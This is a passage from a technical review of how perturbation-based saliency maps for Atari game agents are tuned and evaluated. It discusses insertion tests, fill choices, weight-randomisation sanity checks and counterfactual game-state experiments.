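| RISE | 500 to 3,000 masks, grids of 4 to 24 cells across, p from 0.1 to 0.9, with or without a softmax |
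| LIME | 1,000 to 3,000 samples, three segmentation algorithms with three settings each |

These ranges give 40 combinations for Occlusion Sensitivity, 20 for SARFA and 10 for Noise Sensitivity. The other 4,848, almost 99% of the total, belong to RISE and LIME, which have more settings to combine.

In the search, RISE and LIME always hid areas in black, and Huber and colleagues do not report varying the width of the blur. The radius of the circles determined the spacing between them, so the results do not separate the effect of larger circles from that of wider spacing.

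They wanted settings that worked for both fills and both outputs of the insertion test. For each combination i, they averaged the insertion areas for the black and the random fill, once for the Q-value (Q̄ᵢ) and once for the advantage (Āᵢ). The two averages have different scales, so they standardised each one before adding them:

score(i) = (Q̄ᵢ − μ_Q)/σ_Q + (Āᵢ − μ_A)/σ_A

Here μ is the mean over the combinations and σ is the standard deviation. A score of 0 is average, and a combination one standard deviation above the mean on both outputs scores 2.

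Huber and colleagues do not say whether they calculated μ and σ over all the methods together or for each method separately. Their results show that they standardised Noise Sensitivity separately. They list scores for all ten radii, and these add up to exactly zero, as they must if the ten were standardised on their own. A sum of exactly zero would be very unlikely if the methods had been standardised together.

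The scores can therefore be used to compare settings within a method, but probably not to compare methods. SARFA's best combination scored 7.03 and Noise Sensitivity's best scored 3.08, but this doesn't show that SARFA is more faithful. The highest possible score also depends on how many combinations were tested. Among ten numbers, none can be more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, so none of Noise Sensitivity's ten radii could have scored more than 6. With 40 combinations, the maximum is about 12.5.

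### Ten states in place of 1,000

Running the search on all 1,000 states of the final test would have required nearly 5 million maps (4,918 × 1,000). At an assumed three seconds per map, generating them would have taken 171 days on one graphics card. The insertion tests would have added about two weeks, because each map requires 84 forward passes for each of the two fills. On ten states, the same search takes less than two days.

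Huber and colleagues chose the ten states with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that Amir and Amir published in 2018 for summarising an agent's play. It gives each state an importance value, which is high when the agent's Q-values differ widely between actions, meaning that a wrong move would greatly reduce the expected return. It then picks the most important states but leaves out any that are too similar to those already chosen, as determined by a diversity threshold.

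They compared 22 sets of ten states. Ten sets were random, and 12 came from variants of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. For each set, they ranked 28 versions of Occlusion Sensitivity by their insertion results and compared the ranking with the one from 1,000 Pac-Man states. The closest match came from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with a strict diversity requirement. Its Spearman correlation with the full ranking was 0.96 for the advantage and 0.95 for the Q-value, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. When the algorithm allowed similar states, its sets matched the full ranking less closely than random sets did.

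Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of each pair of settings, was lower, at 0.85 for the advantage and 0.81 for the Q-value. Ranking the 28 settings on ten states therefore put about 28 of the 378 pairs in the wrong order for the advantage and about 36 for the Q-value. Ten states were enough to tell strong settings from weak ones, but a small difference in score may not reflect a real difference between settings.

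The check also covered little of the search. Its 28 versions all used patches of 4 to 10 pixels, while the nine best versions of Occlusion Sensitivity used patches of 1 to 3 pixels. It included no version of RISE or LIME, which made up nearly all the combinations. The correlations of 0.96 and 0.95 are the best of 22 attempts, so they are somewhat inflated. Huber and colleagues call the check a good estimate but not conclusive evidence.

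The ten states appear to have come from Pac-Man alone, although the final tests covered four games. Settings that suit Pac-Man's maze may not suit Breakout's wall of bricks, which could be one reason Breakout was the exception to so many of the insertion results.

### What the three-second limit left out

Because of their limit of three seconds per map, Huber and colleagues did not use the combinations with the highest scores.

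| Method | Best score | Seconds | Best score within the limit | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | 6.76 | 10.94 | 2.33 | 2.80 |
| SARFA | 7.03 | 12.05 | 1.46 | 3.00 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 3.08 | 5.79 | 0.94 | 2.62 |
| RISE | 3.21 | 5.09 | 2.66 | 1.54 |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb | 4.35 | 10.73 | 2.55 | 1.71 |
| LIME, SLIC | 3.99 | 3.13 | 3.86 | 2.08 |
| LIME, Quickshift | 6.24 | 11.38 | 4.23 | 2.75 |

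The limit excluded the best combination for every method, but some methods lost much more than others. SARFA with black circles fell from 7.03 at radius 1 to 1.46 at radius 2, while LIME with SLIC segmentation lost almost nothing. The final tests therefore compared a nearly optimal LIME with SLIC against Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA at settings far from their best. SARFA still led on the advantage under the black fill in three of the four games. It might have led by more with single-pixel circles, which batching would probably have made fast enough.

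For RISE, the score hardly depended on the grid. The four best combinations had grids of 11, 13, 24 and 4 cells across and scored between 3.21 and 2.94, too close to rank reliably from ten states. Using a third as many masks lowered the score by only about half a point. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), which applies random masks to a different problem, the similarity between two inputs, found the usual benefit of more masks, with maps made from different random seeds becoming more alike as the number of masks grew. It also notes that more masks are needed when the masks are finer.

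The best combinations for LIME used small segments. The five leading Quickshift versions also all used a colour ratio of 0. In scikit-image, the library that LIME's standard software uses for segmentation, a ratio of 0 gives colour no weight, so the segments depend only on position and not on what the screen shows. If Huber and colleagues used that library, their best Quickshift maps came from small arbitrary patches, without the superpixels that distinguish LIME from Occlusion Sensitivity.

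### Patch size, colour and softmax

The scores for Occlusion Sensitivity show what happens when only one setting changes.

| Patch width | Black | Grey | Black, softmax | Grey, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 6.76 | 3.44 | 3.42 | 3.03 |
| 2 pixels | 2.33 | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

Widening the black patch by one pixel lowered the score by 4.43 points, more than changing the colour or adding a softmax did. The effects also depend on one another. Changing the colour to grey and adding the softmax each lowered the best score by about 3.3 points, but doing both lowered it by only 3.7. A researcher who varies one setting at a time could therefore misjudge how much each one matters.

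A large patch hides an object together with whatever lies next to it. The ball in Breakout covers only about two pixels once the program has shrunk the frame. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels that hides the ball also hides about 98 other pixels, and all 100 receive the same score.

*SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025) describes the same problem in software that diagnoses machine faults. Larger patches cut the computation, but once the patches were large enough, the map could no longer separate a signal component that indicated the fault from one that did not. *MUPAX* (2025) also reports a loss of accuracy. Doubling the patch width in its perturbation method lowered a classifier's score on masked inputs to 0.86, where 1 is perfect, while using only a tenth of the samples left the score at 0.94.

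The insertion test itself favors small patches, which partly explains the high score for single-pixel patches. The test restores 84 pixels at a time, and a map with 10-pixel patches doesn't show which 84 of the 100 pixels in its top patch should come first. With a black fill, many of the early steps for a coarse map restore black background, which changes nothing.

Perturbing one pixel at a time can also miss important features. Suppose a network recognises the paddle as long as any three of its pixels are visible. Blacking out a single pixel never changes the Q-value, so the paddle scores zero on the map. Hiding the whole paddle with a larger patch does change the Q-value, which shows that the agent depends on it.

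Shrinking the blurred circles did not always raise the score. Noise Sensitivity scored 3.08 at radius 2 but 2.21 at radius 1, perhaps because a very small blurred spot barely alters the frame. At larger radii, its score fell to −3.94 at radius 7 and rose to 0.68 at radius 9. SARFA with blur scored about the same at radius 8 (0.57) as at radius 2 (0.55), and the radius 8 map took less than a tenth of the time. Huber and colleagues do not explain this pattern, and with only ten states some of it may be chance.

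### Swapping the fill in Pac-Man

In the search, the colour of the patch seemed to matter a lot. Huber and colleagues therefore repeated the final tests with grey patches for Occlusion Sensitivity and blurred circles for SARFA, leaving all other settings unchanged. The table gives the mean insertion areas for Pac-Man.

| Output and fill in the test | Occlusion, black | Occlusion, grey | SARFA, black | SARFA, blur | Random maps |
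|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Q-value, random | 0.54 | 2.98 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | −0.13 | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Advantage, random | −0.52 | 0.44 | −0.74 | 1.12 | −0.22 |

Changing the patch from black to grey lowered Occlusion Sensitivity's Q-value score from 3.08 to 0.32 under the black fill and raised it from 0.54 to 2.98 under the random fill. Each version beat random maps under one fill and did worse than them under the other. SARFA's advantage score also fell under the black fill, from 1.70 to 0.23, and rose under the random fill, from −0.74 to 1.12.

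Occlusion Sensitivity's scores change even more on Frostbite, falling from 5.65 to 0.50 under the black fill and rising from 0.56 to 3.54 under the random fill. Breakout again differs, in that grey patches did not improve the Q-value score under the random fill, and SARFA's Q-value score under the black fill was higher with blur (3.00) than with black (1.97).

The swap also changes which method ranks first. With the random fill, Occlusion Sensitivity with grey patches overtook RISE, the previous leader, on the Q-value in Pac-Man, Frostbite and Space Invaders.

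The three ways of hiding a region do different things to a screen with a black background:

| Fill | Small bright ball | Empty black space | Middle of a large bright wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | The ball disappears | Nothing changes | A hole appears |
| Grey | A grey square replaces the ball | A new grey object appears | A darker square with edges appears |
| Blur | The ball fades into the background | Nothing changes unless an object is close by | Almost nothing changes |

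A map made with black patches therefore shows how the output depends on the objects present. Covering empty space with black leaves the input unchanged, so all empty space receives the same score. A grey patch in an empty corridor adds something to the screen, which the network may treat like a ghost. A map made with grey patches therefore also marks places where a new object would change the output.

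This probably explains why grey patches go with the random fill. The random fill puts noise in the empty corridors, and its values average 0.5, halfway between black and white. At the start of the test, the agent may need certain corridors cleared of noise as much as it needs to see the objects. Only a map that ranks the empty places can restore the right ones early.

Huber and colleagues were surprised to find that blurred versions did well under the random fill and badly under the black one, much like grey. For small objects, blur should have behaved more like black, because the blur width of 3 that Greydanus and colleagues used leaves a bright square of 2 by 2 pixels with only about 7% of its brightness at its centre. One possible reason for the result is that blur also spreads an object's light over the empty pixels around it, so those pixels receive a score as well. Researchers had adopted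 blur partly to avoid depending on a choice of colour, but it did not achieve that in this experiment.

The problem was already known in image classifiers. In 2020, *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency mAP Comparison* reported that even supposedly neutral fills affect both the maps and the tests used to evaluate them.

Text models seem less sensitive to such choices, at least in one test. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compared six ways of ordering an input's words by importance, using two ways of removing words and both insertion and deletion. The resulting rankings of the six largely agreed, with Kendall correlations between 0.6 and 1.0. This may be because deleting a word is a more natural change for a language model than a grey square is for a game agent, but that is only a guess.

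### Choosing settings by eye

Adjusting the settings by hand until the map looks reasonable selects for plausibility. Suppose a Breakout agent steers partly by the edge of the brick wall, as Helmboldt's results hint. A researcher tries 20 settings, and 12 produce maps that mark the wall while eight produce maps that mark only the ball and the paddle. The researcher expects the agent to watch the ball, so they take the marks on the wall for noise and keep one of the eight. The published map matches the researcher's expectations because they chose it for that reason, so a reader can learn nothing about the agent from the match.

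Greydanus and colleagues chose the blur method's original settings partly by how the maps looked. The closest match in the benchmark, radius 5, scored −0.84, eighth out of the ten radii. The comparison is rough, because they chose their settings for different agents and the insertion test suits their formula poorly.

People still choose settings by eye. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a study of image classifiers, reports that it selected them "by manual inspection of representative examples". Its occlusion maps use patches of 12 by 12 pixels, moved 8 pixels at a time. Choosing by eye has one advantage here, because the study also reports evaluation scores for the maps, and tuning the settings on those scores would have inflated them.

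Researchers can also choose a method because its maps look right. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* measured how much of each map's saliency fell on the objects in a modified game of Pong, using 50 agents for each of three versions of the game. Gradient maps, SmoothGrad and the blur method all put more than 60% of their saliency on the background. Relevance propagation put the most on the objects, and the researchers took this as support for using it as their main method. Marking the objects makes a map look right, but an agent could also depend on the empty space in front of its paddle.

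The size of the blurred spot may explain much of the saliency on the background. The researchers used the original mask with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. If the network responded only to a ball of 2 by 2 pixels, in proportion to how strongly the ball was blurred, the squared score would spread around the ball in a bell shape with a standard deviation of about 3.5 pixels. Only about 5% of the score would land on the ball, and the other 95% would count as background even though the agent used only the ball.

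The spread can also move saliency from one object to another. The blur and gradient methods gave the agent's score display more weight than relevance propagation did. The researchers suggest that some of this extra weight came from the paddle when it was near the top wall, where the score appears.

Comparisons between agents were more consistent than the absolute amounts. In Breakout, all four methods showed that agents trained with deep Q-learning relied heavily on the bricks, although the size of the effect differed. Using the same settings for two agents gives their maps many of the same distortions, so a difference between the maps is more informative than either map alone.

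### Choosing settings by a test score

Huber and colleagues' search chooses settings by their score on the insertion test rather than by what a researcher expects the agent to use. They then compared the methods on the same test. A setting can score well on it by suiting the test's fills and 84-pixel steps, as well as by producing faithful maps.

Averaging scores over the two fills does not solve this. In Pac-Man, the Q-value scores of Occlusion Sensitivity average 1.81 with black patches and 1.65 with grey ones. The two versions look almost equally good, although each did worse than random maps under one of the fills. Comparing settings by their lower score is a better way to find a map that works under both.

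Chance is another source of error. The more combinations a researcher tries on ten states, the more likely the best-scoring one is to suit those ten states in particular. This affects RISE and LIME most, since they had thousands of combinations between them, while Noise Sensitivity had ten.

For SARFA, the ranking on the ten states did not hold on 1,000 Pac-Man states. On the ten states, black circles with radius 2 scored 1.46 and blurred circles with the same radius scored 0.55. On the 1,000 states, the blurred circles did about as well on the Q-value (an average of 0.81 over the two fills, compared with 0.80) and clearly better on the advantage (0.68 compared with 0.48). The mistake did not affect the final choice, because the blurred version took 6.12 seconds and exceeded the time limit.

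It is safer to tune the settings on some states and test them on others, preferably from separate games, and then to check the best settings with a test not used in the tuning, such as one with hint pixels. No later study appears to have repeated the search on newer agents. Huber and colleagues encourage researchers to run a similar search, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* repeats their advice to first determine which type of perturbation suits the task.

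### Fills that resemble ordinary frames

Black, grey and blurred fills are all artificial. An alternative is to replace the hidden part with something the agent might really have seen there. *InstaSHAP* (2025) distinguishes three common ways to remove a feature. The first replaces it with a fixed reference value, such as a black patch. The second averages over the values the feature takes in general, regardless of the rest of the input. The third, a conditional fill, averages only over values that fit the visible part of the input.

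Researchers have adopted the conditional fill for agents. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) presents SVERL, which uses Shapley values to measure how much each input feature contributes to an agent's behaviour, outcomes and predictions. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that SVERL fills in hidden features according to how often the agent, following its own policy, is in each state that matches the visible ones. Because the fill comes from the agent's own experience, the network does not have to respond to a screen unlike any in the game.

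However, a conditional fill can give credit to something the network ignores. Suppose the ball is on the left and right equally often, and the paddle is on the same side as the ball 90% of the time. The Q-value of "right" is 10 if the ball is on the right and 0 if it is on the left, and the network does not use the paddle. In the current frame, the ball and the paddle are both on the right.

| Visible | Expected Q-value, conditional fill | Expected Q-value, fill that ignores the visible part |
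|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Paddle | 9 | 5 |
| Ball | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

With the conditional fill, the paddle's Shapley value is 2, the average of 9 − 5 and 10 − 10, and the ball's is 3. With the other fill, the paddle's value is 0 and the ball's is 5. The conditional values show what each object reveals about the Q-value. Finding out what the network uses requires the other fill, even though it creates unusual frames in which the ball and the paddle are far apart.

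Conditional fills are also hard to apply to whole screens. Few stored frames match the visible pixels exactly, so a program needs a model that generates suitable content. For photographs, inpainting models can fill a gap with realistic detail. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) lists several earlier uses in medical imaging, including the replacement of lesions with healthy tissue. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) adds an inpainting model to LIME, which by default fills a deleted superpixel with its average colour. This removes the arbitrary choice of fill colour, but the new version also has an arbitrary setting that enlarges the deleted area.

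On an Atari screen, inpainting might replace the score with a different number, whereas a black patch would leave a gap that the agent has never seen.

An inpainting model's own tendencies can also affect the result. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removes objects from photographs and measures how much descriptions of the scene change. To check whether its findings depended on the inpainting model, the study removed the same objects again with a very different model, producing 1,306 new scenes. Its main finding, a gap between people's and AI models' descriptions, remained statistically significant.

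## Randomising the agent's network to test whether the map changes

The result of an insertion test depends on how researchers hide the pixels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that leaves the input intact and instead replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. Researchers then make a new map for the same image and measure how similar it is to the original map.

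### Why the map should change

Everything a network has learned is stored in its weights, so a copy with random weights has the same layers but has learned nothing. If the two networks produce matching maps for the same image, the map must come from the image and the network's design rather than from what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. This output can look like a convincing saliency map even though it involves no trained network.

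"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" ran the test on image classifiers in two ways. The cascading version randomised the output layer first and then one more layer at each step, until no learned weights remained. The independent version randomised a single layer and kept the others. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed when the weights were randomised. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers were random, and so did Guided Grad-CAM.

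Judging the maps by eye would have been misleading. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients over scaled versions of the image, the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps of randomisation, but the signs of the scores had changed. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high if the researchers ignored the signs, and otherwise fell to zero almost immediately.

A map that changes when the network is randomised may still be unfaithful. A map of random noise, generated afresh each time, would pass the test. A method that reversed a faithful map, marking the least important pixels as the most important, would do as well as the faithful one. The test can therefore rule out a method but can't show that its maps are right, so Huber and colleagues did not tune any settings on it.

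### The test on Atari agents

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber and colleagues applied the cascading version of the test to all five perturbation methods. Huber, Weitz and colleagues had already used the test on one form of relevance propagation for agents. For classifiers, *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that its own masking method passed. The Atari benchmark appears to be the first to compare several perturbation methods with this test.

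They used 1,000 states from each of the four games and five randomised versions of the network, giving 20,000 comparisons per method. They measured similarity in three ways and calibrated each measure on 100 pairs of random maps, which should have almost nothing in common.

| Measure | What it compares | Uniform random maps | Gaussian random maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman rank correlation | The order of the pixels by score | 0.0087 | 0.0093 |
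| Structural similarity (SSIM) | Averages, variation and pattern in windows 7 pixels wide | 0.0136 | 0.0374 |
| Correlation of histograms of oriented gradients (HOGs) | The directions of edges in cells of 3 by 3 pixels | 0.0096 | 0.0087 |

Huber and colleagues also treated a map as unchanged if it differed from the original only in sign. They compared the original with both the new map and the new map multiplied by −1, and kept the higher similarity.

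Under this rule, unrelated maps score slightly above zero on average, and coarse ones score higher than fine ones. The expected rank correlation between two unrelated maps is about 0.0095 when each has 7,056 independent pixels, which is close to the calibration values. It rises to about 0.10 when each has only 64 independent areas, roughly what an 8 by 8 grid in RISE produces. A rank correlation of 0.10 could therefore arise by chance for RISE, but not for Occlusion Sensitivity with small patches.

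Most of the methods passed the test. Huber and colleagues say these methods depend on the learned weights about as much as the best gradient and propagation methods did in earlier tests on classifiers. The exceptions were LIME, on one of the three measures, and Noise Sensitivity, when only the output layer was random.

LIME did well on rank correlation and SSIM, but its HOG correlation was very high. Huber and colleagues think this is probably because LIME divides the screen into superpixels without using the network. The maps for the trained and randomised agents therefore have the same segments, and the hard edges between segments dominate the HOGs even when the segments' scores change. This makes the high correlation weak evidence against LIME's scores. The sharp outlines in a LIME map come from the segmentation algorithm, so they are not evidence that the agent recognises an object's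 shape.

### Why Noise Sensitivity barely changed

The output layer turns the network's internal description of the screen into a Q-value for each action. Randomising this layer's weights makes the agent's preferences among the actions arbitrary, yet the Noise Sensitivity maps stayed fairly similar to the originals. The Occlusion Sensitivity maps changed far more, although the two methods work in much the same way. Huber and colleagues made two modified versions of Noise Sensitivity to find out why.

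| Version | Perturbation | What the score measures | Dependence on the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Blurred circles | Squared changes, summed over all actions | Low |
| "Black" | Black circles | Squared changes, summed over all actions | Low |
| "Chosen Action" | Blurred circles | Q-value of the chosen action | Much higher |

Replacing the blur with black made little difference, so the cause was the scoring formula. Huber and colleagues suggest that the original formula measures a general increase in entropy across the outputs because it includes every action. The formula that uses only the chosen action responds to a more specific change. They present the result as the first computational evidence for Puri and colleagues' objection to summing the changes across all actions.

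The formula does not actually contain an entropy, and some algebra, which is not in the benchmark, gives a more precise explanation. Let δ be the change that a perturbation causes in the last hidden layer, the one just before the output. If wₐ is the list of output weights for action a, the Q-value of that action changes by wₐ · δ, and the Noise Sensitivity score is

S = ½ · Σ (wₐ · δ)², summed over all actions

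Now suppose that the output weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ². Each squared term then has an average of σ²‖δ‖², where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ, so with m actions the average score is

E[S] = ½ · m · σ² · ‖δ‖²

The factor ½ · m · σ² is the same for every pixel, so it disappears when the researcher rescales the map. This leaves the squared size of the change in the last hidden layer, which does not depend on the output weights. The map of the randomised agent therefore roughly shows how strongly each part of the screen affects that layer.

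The trained agent's map will look similar if larger changes in the hidden layer also tend to cause larger changes in the learned Q-values. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because a trained output layer could give almost no weight to a large change.

By contrast, the chosen action's score, which is the change in its Q-value, averages zero over random weights for every δ and can be positive or negative. In an invented example, the hidden layer has two units. Blurring the ball lowers their values by 3 and 1, blurring the paddle lowers them by 1 and 2, and blurring the wall has no effect. The learned weights for "left", "stay" and "right" are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 1), and the random ones are (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1).

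| Score | Output weights | Ball | Paddle | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise Sensitivity | Learned | 29.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Noise Sensitivity | Random | 12 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Drop in Q-value of "right" | Learned | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Drop in Q-value of "right" | Random | −2 | 1 | 0 |

Noise Sensitivity ranks the ball first, the paddle second and the wall last with both the learned and the random weights. The drop in the Q-value of "right" gives the same order with the learned weights but puts the ball last with the random ones. Multiplying the last row by −1 puts the paddle below the wall, so it does not restore the original order.

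Some changes to the output layer don't affect a Noise Sensitivity map. Swapping the weights for "left" and "right" makes the agent steer the wrong way, but the map stays the same because it uses a sum over all actions. Reversing the sign of every output makes the agent prefer the action it had valued least, and this doesn't change the map either. Adebayo and colleagues argue that researchers can reject a method for a task if its maps are unaffected by something that matters for the task. By this standard, Noise Sensitivity is unsuitable for explaining why an agent chose one action over another.

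The algebra also implies that the flaw should be worse in games with more actions. If the random weights follow a normal distribution, a score typically deviates from its average by √(2/m) of that average, where m is the number of actions. With the action counts from the emulator's usual settings, the deviation is 71% for Breakout (4 actions), 58% for Space Invaders (6), 47% for Pac-Man (9) and 33% for Frostbite (18). Other things being equal, the map should therefore change least in Frostbite and most in Breakout.

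But comparing the four games is a weak check of this prediction, because they also differ in their objects and in how well the agents play. The benchmark also plots each game's results as curves, without giving numerical values or the number of actions. A better check would compute the score for one Frostbite agent over 1, 4, 9 and all 18 of its actions. If the explanation is right, the map should become less sensitive to the output weights as the number of actions grows.

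The benchmark's repair, "Chosen Action", also changed two things at once. It uses the formula from Occlusion Sensitivity, which includes only one action and does not square the change. According to the algebra, the squared change for a single action would still follow ‖δ‖² on average, but with a much larger typical deviation of 141%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing the square. Huber and colleagues do not report squaring the change for the chosen action alone, which would separate the two effects.

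The result doesn't contradict the hint-pixel experiment, in which the blur method distinguished agents that read the hints from agents that played normally. Greydanus and colleagues trained those agents separately, so the agents differed in every layer, including the hidden layers that determine δ.

The maps may still be right about how much the outputs changed, because the program measures that change directly. An agent with a random output layer may really respond to the same parts of the screen as before. Even with the repair, a map of the chosen action's Q-value can mark the score display.

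### Criticism of the test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that this test can contradict tests of faithfulness for image classifiers. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation changed little when the researchers randomised the network. Yet these methods clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring parts of 1,000 photographs and measured the effect on the prediction. Similarly, Guided Grad-CAM did better than ordinary Grad-CAM in Helmboldt's Breakout experiments, although only ordinary Grad-CAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test.

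One explanation is that noise makes maps less similar. SSIM depends on how strongly two maps vary together, and random noise in one map is uncorrelated with the other map. A noisy method can therefore score better on this test than a smooth one without being more faithful.

This could affect RISE and LIME in the benchmark, because both use random samples. If the program drew new masks for each randomised network, the RISE map would have changed somewhat even with the learned weights intact. Huber and colleagues do not say whether they reused the masks. A simple control would be to measure the similarity between two RISE maps of the same trained agent made with different masks.

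Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same. If the lower layers do not respond to part of the image, the output layer cannot respond to it either, whatever its weights, so a faithful map gives that part a score of zero both before and after the randomisation.

In Atari games, much of the map can stay the same because blackening or blurring the empty background has no effect on any network, trained or random. This particularly affects squared scores, which are never negative. The empty background therefore always has the lowest score, and every Noise Sensitivity map matches the original at least there.

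Even where the network does respond, random weights tend to preserve the relative importance of strong signals. Binder and colleagues prove this for a single neuron with normally distributed random weights. The neuron receives input from two equally large groups of units, and every unit in one group is at least 10 times as active as any unit in the other. If the stronger group's contribution is positive, the probability that the weaker group contributes more is at most about 3%. The algebra for Noise Sensitivity uses a similar effect, but it concerns changes in the hidden layer's activity rather than the activity itself.

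They conclude that researchers should use the test only to determine whether randomisation affects a map, not to rank methods that pass. The benchmark's curves therefore do not justify preferring RISE to SARFA, for example. The finding about Noise Sensitivity is stronger because it does not depend on comparing different methods. The original and "Chosen Action" versions use the same blurred circles and differ only in how they calculate the score.

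Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that whether a method passes can also depend on the task. In a standard set of handwritten digits, each image contains only a digit. A random network may respond mainly to the digit, which a correct map of the trained network should also mark. The two maps then look alike even if the method is sensitive to the weights.

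They therefore built tasks in which only part of the image mattered. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a shape, and they trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, and only one determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks and marked the relevant object. The evidence consists of example maps, but it shows that the choice of images caused at least part of the earlier failure.

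Yona and Greenfeld do not dispute that a useful map must depend on the network, but they worry that, once researchers choose suitable tasks, the test may be so easy to pass that it cannot separate good methods from bad ones. Like the digit images, Atari screens have a few bright objects on a dark background. An equivalent task for agents would show two games side by side and let the agent control only one. A random network would probably respond to both games, while a faithful map of the trained agent should mostly mark the one the agent controls.

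Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to fix the test instead, first in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and then in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Their "Smooth" version samples repeatedly to reduce the effect of noise. Their "Efficient" version checks whether the map becomes more complex after they randomise the whole network, rather than comparing maps for similarity. They report that both versions were more reliable in their experiments.

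The Efficient version would suit slow perturbation methods because it needs only one extra map per state. For the benchmark's 4,000 states, that would cut the maps per method from 24,000 to 8,000. However, it randomises all the layers at once, so it could miss a flaw like the one in Noise Sensitivity, which Huber and colleagues found by randomising the output layer alone.

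## Changing the game itself to test what saliency maps suggest

People draw conclusions from saliency maps, for example that a Breakout agent aims at the tunnel in the brick wall. Atrey and colleagues tested such conclusions by changing the game, for instance by moving the tunnel, and making new maps. Randomising an agent's weights can show that a map depends on what the agent learned, but it does not test these conclusions.

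### Claims without experiments

They first surveyed how researchers used saliency maps of agents. Of 90 papers, 11 used the maps to support claims about agents, with 46 claims in all. Every claim treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 (87%) also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three claims (7%) came with further experimental evidence.

| Kind of map | Claims | With an explanation of behaviour | With further evidence |
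|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Whole objects | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention module | 9 | 8 | 0 |

The three tested claims come from two papers. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that a Pac-Man agent had memorised its movements, so they added a pellet next to a path it had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its old moves. In Space Invaders, they inverted a triangular formation of enemy ships, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and co-authors suspected that an agent in Seaquest, a submarine game, had not learned to surface for oxygen. When they let it play, it died mostly of suffocation.

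The sample is small and uneven. Seventeen of the 46 claims come from one 2018 paper by Yang and co-authors, and eight come from Greydanus and colleagues, so the percentages depend heavily on how many claims each paper made. But the lack of testing is serious by any count, since nine of the 11 papers tested none of their claims.

Some claims were too vague to test. One paper said a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could disprove this. They also suspect that people expect agents to see a game as humans do, in terms of objects and aims, and read the maps accordingly.

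### Changing the game's state

A game program stores a state, such as the positions of the objects and the current score, and draws each screen from it. A black patch or a blur changes the screen without changing the state, so it often produces a picture the game could never draw. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the state and let the game draw the new screen. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets researchers set the state directly.

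Changing the game state is also a better way to test these claims than blurring pixels. The claim that an agent aims at tunnels applies to tunnels wherever they are, so blurring the pixels of one tunnel cannot test it. However, the researcher has to avoid changing something else that matters. For example, moving the player's character also changes its distance from every enemy.

To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form:

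{concepts} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

For the tunnel, the claim becomes that the salient bricks show that the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel. A researcher can test this by changing the bricks in the game and checking whether the saliency and the behaviour change as predicted.

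They tested three claims on agents that play Breakout and Amidar. They trained the agents for 40 million iterations with A2C, a close relative of A3C. They made blur maps, gradient maps and object maps, which are made by hiding one whole object at a time. To measure an object's saliency, they averaged the map over a box around the object.

### A moved tunnel in Breakout

A tunnel through the wall lets the ball bounce around above the bricks and destroy many of them. In one frame, the blur map strongly highlighted the tunnel. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the map should highlight a tunnel in another place in much the same way.

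The researchers mirrored the brick wall from left to right, and in another version also mirrored the ball and paddle. Saliency did not follow the tunnel in either version. They also slid the wall sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle's position on the right might have explained this difference, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left. The pattern was still not symmetric. They present these results as maps and curves, without a numerical estimate of the effect.

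They conclude that the saliency depends heavily on where the tunnel is, so the claim does not hold for all tunnels. This result does not show whether the agent used the tunnel in the original frame. A mirrored screen is a legal game state, but it may be unfamiliar to the agent. An agent that always digs on the same side will rarely have seen a tunnel on the other side, and may not have learned to use one there.

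### A false score in Amidar

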